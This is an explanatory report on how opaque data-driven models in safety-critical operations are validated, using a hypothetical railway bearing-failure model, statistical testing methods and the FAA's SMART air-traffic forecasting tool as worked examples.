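# Validating opaque data-driven models in safety-critical operations

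## What these models do and who has to check them

A data-driven model is a computer program that derives its behaviour from records of past events rather than from rules written by an engineer. Railways use such models to predict which components will fail, hospitals use them to rank patients by risk, and air traffic authorities use them to forecast congestion. A wrong prediction in these settings can injure people, so somebody has to show that the model is fit for a stated use in stated conditions. This work is called *validation*. Machine-learning engineers also use the term "validation set" for a portion of data with which they tune a model during training, but good results on that set do not validate the model in this sense.

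A model is *opaque* when the person checking it cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because it is too complex or because the supplier withholds the details. Opaque models are harder to validate, but three groups still have to check them: the operators who act on the output, the regulators who permit or forbid the model's use, and accident investigators.

### From past records to a recommendation

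A hypothetical railway has 10,000 wheel bearings. Trackside sensors measure each bearing's temperature and vibration, and the maintenance system records its age and mileage. Once a month, a model estimates each bearing's chance of failing within the next month.

To build the model, engineers collect old monthly records and attach a *label* to each, which is the recorded outcome they train the model to predict. Here the label is "bearing failed" or "bearing did not fail" in the following month. If the workshop kept poor records of failures, the engineers might use "bearing replaced" instead. This is a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome of interest. Workshops also replace healthy bearings, so a model trained on this label would predict replacements rather than failures.

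One of the simplest models multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁ × temperature + w₂ × vibration + …

Training means finding the weights. The training software starts from arbitrary values, computes p for every old record and adds up a penalty of −ln(p) for each bearing that failed and −ln(1 − p) for each that did not. A failure the model scored at 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, while one scored at 0.01 adds 4.6. The software then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats the process until the total stops falling. If hot bearings failed more often in the records, the weight on temperature tends to go up, without anyone entering a rule that hot bearings fail. Training a neural network works in much the same way, but with thousands or millions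 of weights and a far more complicated formula.

The number p is the score. A model has good *calibration* when its predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, about 2 in every 100 bearings with a score near 0.02 should go on to fail, and failure rates should match the other scores too. The system issues a recommendation, such as "withdraw this wheelset for inspection", only when the score is above a threshold. People choose the threshold, usually after training. A lower threshold catches more failing bearings but also sends more sound ones to the workshop.

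The railway produces 120,000 scores a year, and 60 of them precede a failure. The *base rate*, how often the event occurs among all the cases scored, is therefore 0.05%. The model flags 54 of the 60, which gives a *miss rate* (the share of real events that it fails to flag) of 10%. It also flags 1% of the sound bearings, and this share of harmless cases is its *false alarm rate*. Both figures look respectable until someone counts the alarms. One per cent of 119,940 is about 1,200, so the share of alarms that are real is

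54 / (54 + 1,200) ≈ 4.3%.

In an average month the workshop opens up about 104 bearings and finds four or five that were about to fail. Almost 96% of the model's alarms are false, even though its false alarm rate is 1%, because the base rate of failure is so low. A buyer who hears only the false alarm rate will be surprised by how many alarms are false. On a fleet where failures were ten times as common, 31% of the alarms from a model with the same miss rate and false alarm rate would be real.

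Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging the bearing model. The model gets 99.0% of its 120,000 predictions right, but a program that never raised an alarm would get 99.95% right and miss every failure.

### Two kinds of opacity

An engineer can read a bearing model with a dozen weights in an afternoon. She can see that temperature counts for more than age and work out by hand why a particular bearing crossed the threshold. With a neural network of a million weights, she can still print every number and repeat every multiplication, but the steps no longer give her a reason she can check against what she knows about bearings. This is opacity from complexity, and it affects the model's builders as much as anyone else.

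A model can be opaque because its supplier withholds the details. The supplier might sell the railway that same dozen-weight model as a sealed service and treat the weights as a trade secret. Only the supplier's engineers could then explain its alarms. Opacity therefore depends on who is examining the model, and one that its maker understands may be opaque to the operator and the accident investigator.

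Withholding and complexity call for different remedies. A contract clause, a licence condition or a subpoena can end withholding, but none of them helps with complexity, since a regulator who receives a million weights can understand little from them. Many commercial models are both withheld and complex, so disclosure removes only one obstacle. Permission to run the model on chosen inputs and compare its output with known outcomes helps in both cases, because the test does not require seeing inside the model. Suppliers can refuse that permission too, and they can also withhold the training data and their own test results. These refusals may matter more to a checker than secrecy about the weights.

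### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

Engineers have long made conventional software safe mainly by keeping written links between requirements, code and tests. Suppose a system must raise an alarm if a bearing is more than 60 degrees hotter than the air. A programmer writes the code for this, and a tester writes tests for differences just below, at and just above 60 degrees. A reviewer then follows the links in both directions to find requirements that have no code and code that no requirement calls for. Under DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, developers must supply such links, and for the most critical functions they must also show that their tests exercised every decision in the code.

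A trained model breaks this chain in several places. The railway can write "flag bearings that are about to fail", but it cannot translate that requirement into rules for temperature and vibration. If it could, it would have programmed those rules instead of training a model. Reading the code also tells the reviewer little, because the lines that multiply inputs by weights are generic and may be flawless even when the weights flag the wrong bearings. Measures of test coverage lose their meaning too, because in a simple network a single bearing's record can exercise nearly every line of code without showing how the model will handle the next record.

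Conventional software and learned models also differ in what counts as a defect. If conventional software raises no alarm for a failing bearing that meets the written condition, it has a bug, and someone fixes it. The bearing model misses six failures a year while working as designed. Engineers can retrain it to catch one of the six, but retraining may change every weight, which can cause new misses elsewhere, so they have to rerun all the old tests.

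Ordinary assurance still applies to the code around the model that reads the sensors, stores the scores and displays the alarms. *Traceability*, the ability to follow a recommendation back to the input, model version, training data, requirement and human decision behind it, also remains possible for anyone who keeps the records. But no one can link a written requirement to the particular numbers in the model that fulfil it. Measured performance has to replace that link, and it counts only within the *operating domain*, the conditions in which people intend to use the model and for which evidence exists.

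The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control and regulates aviation safety, is buying two kinds of software under one contract. The first, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), will replace an ageing system for managing traffic flow. According to the FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*, the new system's scope is equivalent to requirements already fixed for the old one, so an assessor can check it against each of those requirements. MeriTalk describes the second product as an enhancement within FMDS that uses predictive AI. An assessor can't check its forecasts the same way, because nobody can list every correct forecast in advance.

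### SMART, a forecasting tool for air traffic

That second product is Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, or SMART. In June 2026, the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, to build it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes a planning layer that works alongside the agency's existing systems. SMART takes in airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints, predicts traffic flows, and looks for conflicts between planned flights before they depart. It then suggests routes and departure times. It draws on some 200 data streams, and Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, classifies it as predictive machine learning rather than the generative kind that writes text.

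Operations began on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. "We slow roll this," Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*, citing Aviation Week, reports that FAA adviser Steve Fulton had already said operators were telling the agency it was going too fast. The controllers' union told NPR that it had played no part in the design, testing or implementation, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

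On 9 October a group of House Democrats sent a letter asking for a pause (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Their many questions included which AI models SMART uses, how the FAA had validated their accuracy, how the tool performs in severe weather or with degraded data, and whether anyone had completed and signed a safety risk document. The signatories had seen no safety evaluation or test report. They understood that a 90-day evaluation, which would have run to 20 December, would come before any national use. Four days after the letter, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, to examine the FAA's risk assessments and performance standards.

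The FAA expanded SMART to all 22 of its en route control centres on 10 November, 50 days after the start. On 24 November two dozen House Democrats wrote again, complaining that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" proving that SMART was properly validated before the expansion (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). They asked for the data behind the validation by 30 November.

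The FAA defends SMART by pointing to the tool's limited role. Its staff review every suggestion, and local facility leaders can accept or reject them, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. Controllers still keep aircraft apart. Duffy has called the tool essentially "dumb AI", CNA reported. This limited role affects how much harm a bad suggestion could do, so it is fair to ask less of SMART than of a system that steers aircraft. But it does not show that the suggestions are good, and the protection from review depends on how often reviewers catch a bad one.

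The FAA has also been imprecise about SMART's intended use, on which any validation depends. According to FedScoop's account of the launch, SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, but the FAA's fact sheet describes it as helping controllers separate aircraft. If the purpose is punctuality, comparing delays would provide much of the evidence needed. If SMART is meant to help with separation, validation requires evidence on controllers' workload and on what happens when the forecast is badly wrong.

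The public figures so far cover benefits. Ryan reports that, according to a 10 November FAA statement, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help since the launch, which is fewer than four a day. The average saving per flight was 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel. The figures don't include how many suggestions staff rejected, how often predicted congestion failed to appear, or how often congestion occurred without a warning.

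Officials also said, Davis reports, that SMART went through phased operational testing, employee training and assessments before it left the Washington area, but their statement gave no results. The FAA's only public response to the letter of 24 November was that it would answer the lawmakers directly, and the press had reported no answer by the first days of December. At a House hearing on 1 December, Representative Hank Johnson told the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, that the agency should make sure SMART is tested and evaluated. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) reports the remark but no reply to it.

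The FAA may have done this work and may hold the evidence internally, but people outside the agency cannot currently tell whether SMART has been validated well. The lawmakers have also made their own case less clear in places. In October, for example, they worried that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information, which is a failing of text generators. A forecasting tool is more likely to produce a plausible but wrong number.

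### Models that read incident reports

The FAA also uses AI to find patterns in its safety records for analysts to read. In Univision's *La Administración Federal de Aviación usará IA para tu vuelo*, Jodi Baker, a safety official at the agency, says that the FAA regularly runs AI over incident reports, including the narrative parts, and that people validate the results. For example, several databases spell "Boeing 737" in different ways, and a trained model can merge the spellings, which used to take staff hours. In a 2024 paper on large language models, the FAA proposed a more ambitious use, matching accident and incident reports to the agency's risk models, a task too laborious for panels of experts.

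A separate contract covers Foundry, Palantir's data-analysis product. Jalopnik, citing Politico, reports that Foundry will search scattered federal data for actions or locations that cause more airport safety problems than normal. The first year of development will cost an estimated $4 million, and people will review the findings before the FAA turns them into guidance or investment. Dubois reports in *EASA, FAA And IATA Plan Growing AI Use For Incident Analysis* that AI use is also growing at the European Union's aviation safety agency and the airlines' international trade association.

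These tools seem less risky than SMART because they don't change any flight's route, but their errors are harder to notice. A poor traffic forecast becomes obvious within hours, when it can be compared with the actual congestion. If a model files reports of near-collisions under the wrong heading, the hotspot doesn't appear on anyone's list, and reviewers who see only the findings can't tell that it is missing.

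### Who needs to know what

An operator needs to know whether the model works on its own equipment and how much labour the alarms will require. The invented railway has to staff about 1,250 inspections a year and needs a plan for days when the sensors or the model are down. It sees the inputs, the outputs and, eventually, what happened to each bearing, which is more than any outsider sees. If it bought the model, however, it may well lack the training data and the results of the supplier's failed tests. It will also hear about successes elsewhere. For example, Air Space Intelligence stresses in *ASI Selected by FAA to Modernize the National Airspace System* (2026) that its technology already runs at scale with major airlines. That experience is relevant, but an airline plans only its own flights, while a national authority has to balance everyone's, so validation for the first use does not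 transfer to the second without further evidence.

Regulators have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough for the proposed use, and who is responsible for the model when it changes. They mostly see what the applicant submits, often a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe), but they can refuse permission until they see more. In the SMART dispute, the FAA is both operator and regulator, so much of the outside checking falls to Congress and its auditors. According to the lawmakers' October letter, a White House budget office memorandum classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact and requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and operator training. The lawmakers asked whether the Transportation Department had put SMART in that class and, if it had not, for the written determination. As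 members of the minority, they could not compel an answer. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both chambers, and with it the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027.

Investigators come last and need the most detail, but only about one recommendation at one moment. They need the inputs as the model received them, the version that was running, the score, the threshold, what the screen showed and what the user did. They often have legal powers to demand records that an operator never obtained from its supplier, but those powers don't help if nobody kept the records, or if the supplier has since retrained the model and discarded the old weights. This makes it very important to know, as the October letter asks, whether the FAA logs SMART's recommendations and their acceptance or rejection.

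The question of whether a model had contributed to a failure came up three days after the national expansion. On 13 November, a telecommunications fault led the FAA to halt departures across the country for more than four hours, and the lawmakers' next letter mentioned the expansion and the outage together. The FAA ruled SMART out because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports Bedford's later preliminary explanation that a technician forced through the installation of a router on a faulty fibre line and the resulting flood of signals spread across the network. The FAA could rule SMART out this time without examining the model, but showing that the systems are not directly connected would not be enough after an incident in which a person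 had accepted a SMART suggestion that affected a controller's workload or an aircraft's route.

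## Setting the required performance and the evidence needed to show it

SMART, or any other model, can pass or fail a test only against a required performance, so somebody has to set that requirement before testing starts. A miss rate of 10% may be harmless if another safeguard catches the misses, but intolerable if the model works alone. Engineers therefore derive the requirement from the system around the model. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, advises looking at the whole system before analysing the hazards of the AI component.

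### The decision, the operating domain and the hazards

The invented railway first writes down the decision its bearing model influences, which is whether to withdraw a wheelset for inspection this month. It also records who decides, how long they have and what they would do without the model. The decision determines how to measure failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a failure rate per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and a probability of failure on demand for one that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. The bearing model is closer to the shutdown system, so the relevant measure is the share of failing bearings it misses, however many hours it runs.

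The railway then defines the operating domain. It might list the bearing types, axle loads, speeds and air temperatures for which it has records, and require that the sensors have been calibrated within the past year. The definition must also include how often each condition occurs, because the miss rate is an average over all the conditions in which the model is used. If the model does badly in hard frost, a severe winter will raise its miss rate even though the model is unchanged and every reading lies within the domain's limits. For the same reason, a good result in one place may not hold in another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's measured reliability from one environment to another.

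The railway also needs a rule for cases outside the domain, such as going back to inspection by mileage, and a way to recognise those cases. A thermometer can detect frost, but there may be no sensor to detect that a supplier has changed the grease. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a system may itself rely on machine learning to tell whether it is inside its domain, and will then sometimes be wrong about that too.

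The next step is to set separate limits for misses and false alarms, because their hazards differ. A failing bearing that the model misses can overheat, seize and derail a train. A false alarm takes up workshop time and may lead to a cancelled service, and after enough of them the staff may stop taking alarms seriously. If the workshop can open 1,500 bearings a year and 54 of those are about to fail, that leaves room for 1,446 false alarms among the 119,940 healthy bearings, so the false alarm rate must stay below about 1.2%. The limit on misses must be based on the risk of derailment.

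### Working back from the tolerable risk

Suppose the railway will tolerate one derailment from a failed bearing every 30 years, and one undetected failure in ten causes a derailment. It can then tolerate one undetected failure every three years, or 0.33 a year. The model has a backup, a trackside detector that stops any train with a bearing more than 60 degrees hotter than the air. If the detector catches 95% of the failing bearings that the model misses, then

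undetected failures a year = 60 × (model's miss rate) × 0.05.

This stays below 0.33 if the model misses no more than 11% of failures. The railway rounds that limit down to 10%. The model may then miss up to six failures a year, the detector catches all but 0.3 of them on average, and the railway can expect a derailment about every 33 years.

The result depends heavily on what the 95% describes. The detector's supplier probably measured it on failing bearings in general, and the railway needs the figure for the few that its model misses. The correct formula is

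P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(detector misses, given that the model has missed).

Multiplying 10% by 5% is right only if the detector also misses 5% of the failures that the model misses. A detector that misses 5% of all failing bearings misses three a year. In the worst case, the model misses the same three, so undetected failures rise from 0.3 to 3 a year and derailments to about one every three years. Neither supplier's tests would reveal this overlap, because the model would still miss 10% of failures and the detector 5%.

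A partial overlap does much of the same damage. Suppose one failing bearing in ten is "quiet", meaning that it gives off little heat until shortly before it seizes, and that both safeguards are bad at spotting quiet ones:

| Kind of failure | Failures a year | Model misses | Detector misses | Both miss, a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 6 | 82% | 41% | 2.02 |
| Other | 54 | 2% | 1% | 0.01 |
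| All | 60 | 10% | 5% | 2.03 |

The two safeguards share no parts, and within each row they miss failures independently of each other. The railway still has two undetected failures a year, nearly seven times as many as it calculated.

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to build very reliable systems from several programs written by separate teams to the same specification. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input,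 another is more likely to fail on it too.

Testing is a poor way to rule out such an overlap when both safeguards rarely fail. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a tester who ran them for a century would probably see no joint failure and could wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

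### A worked requirement for an aircraft warning

Aviation engineers already set requirements from the top down. They give each hazardous event a maximum probability, with lower limits for worse consequences, and divide it among the parts of the aircraft. They do this for hardware, but the standards for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and demand a more rigorous development process instead. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

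*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) extends the top-down method to a neural network in an emergency braking system, which uses a camera to look for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. Pai considers only the system's warning to the pilots. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a failure of the warning counts as minor and may happen at most once in a thousand flight hours. Pai then uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an event back to component failures, to set the sign detector's failure limit at 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this limit because an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight. The detector may miss a sign in no more than 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.

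The system takes 12 images in the time available and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It takes seven or more missed images to miss a sign. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, where the chance of missing a sign is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. So a network that overlooks one image in ten could, on these assumptions, be good enough for a system that may overlook only one sign in 5,000.

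Consecutive video frames are not independent, because glare that hides the sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. Pai concedes this but argues that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirement, and that testers must verify the finished component on realistic sequences without relying on that assumption. This verification matters because a network that misses all 12 images of one sign in ten has a per-image miss rate of exactly 0.1, yet it misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the allowance. Only a test that counts missed signs over whole approaches would reveal this failure.

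Pai also estimates how many images a test needs, using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a measured error rate lies far from the true one:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the two rates and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent images, so cutting a few hundred videos into frames would not be enough. The inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of data, and Pai notes that other methods may need fewer images if their assumptions hold. The requirements, however, are optimistic. They assume a working camera and no other object that looks like the sign, and Pai admits that leaving out false detections in individual images makes them too optimistic.

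### How many failures show a 10% miss rate

The railway now has a requirement of 10% and needs to know how many failing bearings it must test the model on. Suppose it tries n of them and the model catches every one. If the true miss rate were p and the misses were independent, the chance of this perfect result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The railway can reject, at 95% confidence, any value of p that gives a perfect result less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies

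(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. This gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 cases without a miss, for example, the miss rate is probably below 3%.

For a miss rate of 10% the exact formula gives 28.4, so the model must catch 29 failures in a row. At 60 failures a year, that takes about six months. The failures must resemble those that will occur in service, and the model must not be retrained during the test. The railway must also fix the number in advance, because the calculation doesn't hold if it picks a run of 29 successes out of a longer record.

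The test can also reject good models. A model that misses exactly 10% of failures has a 4.7% chance of passing, as the railway intends, but one that misses only 2% still fails the test 44% of the time. The railway can allow for an unlucky miss by testing on more failures. One miss in 46 failures, or two in 61, supports the same claim as none in 29.

The record from the previous year, 54 failures caught out of 60, falls well short of this. The best estimate of the miss rate is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 20%, so the model may miss anywhere from three to twelve failures in an average year. If it misses twelve and a detector catches 95% of those, the railway should expect a derailment every 17 years instead of every 33. A supplier who reports a 10% miss rate from 60 failures has therefore not shown that the model meets a 10% requirement.

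The same year of data gives a precise estimate of the false alarm rate. With some 120,000 scores from sound bearings, the interval around 1% is roughly 0.94% to 1.06%, or a little wider because the same bearings are scored every month. Operators of models that predict rare events typically learn soon how much work the alarms cause, but may wait years to learn how many failures the model misses.

### One failure in a billion hours

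For a system that runs continuously, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate per hour. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ, which is the rule of three again. Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Showing that a system meets the requirement takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

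Butler and Finelli found no practical way to shorten the testing needed for flight controls. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, testing one copy of the system would take an average of 1.1 million years to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system makes decisions infrequently. If it handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing would take 16 days.

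Testing in 16 days is possible only if the tester has nearly 14 million inputs and knows the right answer to each. The bearing model gives one score a month for each bearing, or 120,000 a year across the railway, so recording nearly 14 million would take more than a century. Testing of predictive models is usually limited by a shortage of recorded outcomes, which a faster computer can't fix.

Another approach is to keep fixing faults and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program whose failure probability had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as testers removed bugs. On that trend, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in a command and control system, where a 3.6-fold improvement in the time between failures took almost 12 times as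 much testing. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, which only another long run without failures can rule out. Retraining a model can also introduce new faults, so it requires another such run.

The argument reached a wider public through self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they matched the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If no one died, the cars would need to cover 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring that same death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and ordinary crashes are common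 enough that a few million miles without one could support a useful claim. Death rates are hard to demonstrate because deaths are rare, and the difficulty grows as the cars get safer.

For conventional software, engineers can add formal proofs to the evidence from testing, but according to the National Academies, such methods do not scale to large neural networks.

### Starting from what the assessor already believes

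The rule of three ignores anything known about a model before the test, although someone usually knows something. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor use that knowledge by starting with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updating it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini showed that this helps little when the assessor starts with no relevant knowledge. After t hours without a failure, that assessor should give only even odds that the system will run another t hours without failing. An assessor who wants even odds on a million hours, but is prepared to test for only a thousand, must therefore have more or less believed before testing that the system would last a million.

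A strong prior simplifies the calculation but is hard to defend. Assessors often choose a distribution for mathematical convenience, and its shape adds assumptions they never intended. When tests produce few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) address this with *conservative Bayesian inference* in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states only what they can justify, such as "I am 80% confident that the miss rate is at most 2%". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

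For a test without failures, the least favourable prior is easy to find. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the miss rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the railway wants to rule out. The pessimist puts all of θ at exactly ε, the worst value that the statement allows. The rest goes just above p, where the model breaks the requirement but has the best chance of passing the test anyway. Bayes' theorem then gives

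confidence that the miss rate is at most p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With θ = 0.8, ε = 0.02 and p = 0.1, the railway reaches 95% confidence after 19 failures caught in a row. With θ = 0.5 it needs 35, more than the 29 from the rule of three. The comparison is only rough, because the 95% in the rule of three describes how often the test would catch a bad model, while the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this particular model.

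If the test might include a failure, the assessor must also believe in a lower limit on the failure rate, such as the rate at which tyres or engines fail. Zhao and colleagues require this limit in their version, which they developed for self-driving cars because those do crash. Without it, the pessimist could place all of θ at a failure rate of zero, and a single failure would eliminate the assessor's favourable belief.

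Zhao and colleagues say that some targets remain out of reach. Under the formula, an assessor who is already 90% sure that a system fails less than once in ten billion hours would still need about 830 million failure-free hours to be 95% sure that it fails less than once in a billion hours. The method is much more useful for moderate requirements. It assumes that failures occur independently at a constant rate, so the model and its surroundings must not change during the test. Zhao and colleagues have a separate version for a new release or environment, in which the assessor must state how the old and new failure rates are related.

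Critics can reasonably ask where the 80% comes from. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, the record of similar systems, and checks on a simple safety monitor that can stop the vehicle without using machine learning. There is less evidence to draw on for an opaque model without such a monitor. A supplier's good record is some evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an assessor with no other knowledge should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. This could justify a useful prior for a modest miss rate if someone had checked those ten models, but not for a requirement of one failure in a billion hours, because nobody could have established that the earlier projects succeeded.

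### Testing where failures are most likely

A tester can save effort by concentrating on the conditions in which a model is likely to fail and then correcting for how often they occur. The National Academies give a reason to do this with learned models, which tend to be accurate on common cases at the expense of rare ones. In the bearing example, 60 failures chosen at random include only about six quiet ones. The railway could instead run 50 quiet and 50 other bearings to failure on a test rig. If the model missed 41 of the quiet ones and one of the others, the estimated miss rate in service would be

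0.1 × 41/50 + 0.9 × 1/50 = 10%.

This gives the same overall figure as before and shows much more clearly where the misses come from. But the railway must know what share of all failures are quiet. The figure assumes a tenth, and if the share is really a fifth, the miss rate is 18%.

The reduction in testing is much larger for very rare events. Suppose a control system can fail dangerously only when two of its sensors disagree, and they disagree once in a million hours. To keep its rate of dangerous failure below one in a billion hours, the system must fail in fewer than one in a thousand disagreements. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that it does would take 3,000 staged disagreements without a failure, rather than 3 billion hours of ordinary operation without one.

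The weak point is the word "only", because someone has to show that the system almost never fails when the sensors agree, and testing that directly would take the 3 billion hours again. An engineer may be able to argue it from the design of conventional software, but an opaque model usually has no design to argue from, and the dangerous condition may be one that nobody thought to list. The staged cases must also behave like real ones. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They warn that confidence is then limited by doubt about whether the test equipment, and the program that decides which answers are right, can be trusted.

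### Requiring less of the model

Littlewood and Strigini recommended in 1993 that designers consider designing systems so that no single piece of software has to be extraordinarily reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time did this by never crediting safety-critical software with a failure probability better than 1 in 10,000 demands, which a tester could support with about 30,000 successful demands. Separate safeguards had to provide any further reliability required. The 2011 paper reports that requirements had nevertheless become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand, compared with 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B two decades earlier. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who had attributed to them a universal limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They replied that what an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence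 available. Where the evidence cannot support a requirement, the authorities can set a less demanding one, at least for the early years, but they should then defend it openly as a decision about acceptable risk.

In the bearing example, the separate safeguard is the trackside detector. Without it, the model could miss no more than 0.56% of failures, and the railway would need 538 catches in a row, or nine years of failures, to show that. With it, 29 catches in a row are enough. But the railway must also show that the detector catches 95% of the model's misses. By the same formula, that requires 59 catches in a row, which would take ten years at six misses a year, longer than testing the model alone. The detector saves time only if engineers have good grounds, apart from test results, to believe that it does not miss the same failures as the model. An acoustic detector would give them better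 grounds than one that measures heat, as long as quiet failures still make a sound it can detect.

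## Checking the incident and operating records the model learned from

The calculations so far assumed that the railway knows about all 60 of its bearing failures a year, but it knows only about those that somebody noticed and recorded. Engineers use the same records to train and test the model, so distorted records can produce a bad model with good test results. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that developers of learned models typically replace the detailed specification with representative data sets. An error in the records can therefore do as much damage as an error in the specification of conventional software. Anyone with access to the records can look for such errors, even if the model is opaque.

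### From a failing bearing to a row in a database

When a bearing starts to fail on a freight wagon, the failure enters the records only if somebody notices it. If a mechanic changes the wheelset the next day because of a worn tread, the bearing is scrapped with it and the database shows a routine replacement. A mechanic who finds the damage still has to report it, which takes time and may lead to questions about the last inspection.

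A clerk then classifies the report. "Box running warm, changed set" could go under overheating, bearing failure or wheelset replacement, and two clerks may choose differently. Next, an analyst matches the workshop's reports to the sensor readings by wheelset number. One mistyped digit can create two wrong labels, because a sound bearing is recorded as failed and the failed one as sound. Finally, a script labels each monthly record according to whether a failure followed. If the script uses the date the clerk entered the report instead of the date of the failure, it may label the wrong month.

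Large, well-run databases lose information in the same ways. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA, collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 reports in 2023. Two analysts screen each report and combine reports of the same event into one record. Analysts then select reports for full analysis, code them into fixed categories, remove anything that identifies the reporter and destroy the originals. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports reach the database. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to other agencies, so those never enter it.

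NASA selects reports for their safety content, which suits a reader looking for hazards but not a model that has to learn how common each hazard is. The surviving records also have gaps and errors. Until 1995, NASA removed the make and model of the aircraft, so nobody can use the older records to compare aircraft types. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports. This matters because, according to the FAA, even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in clear-air turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

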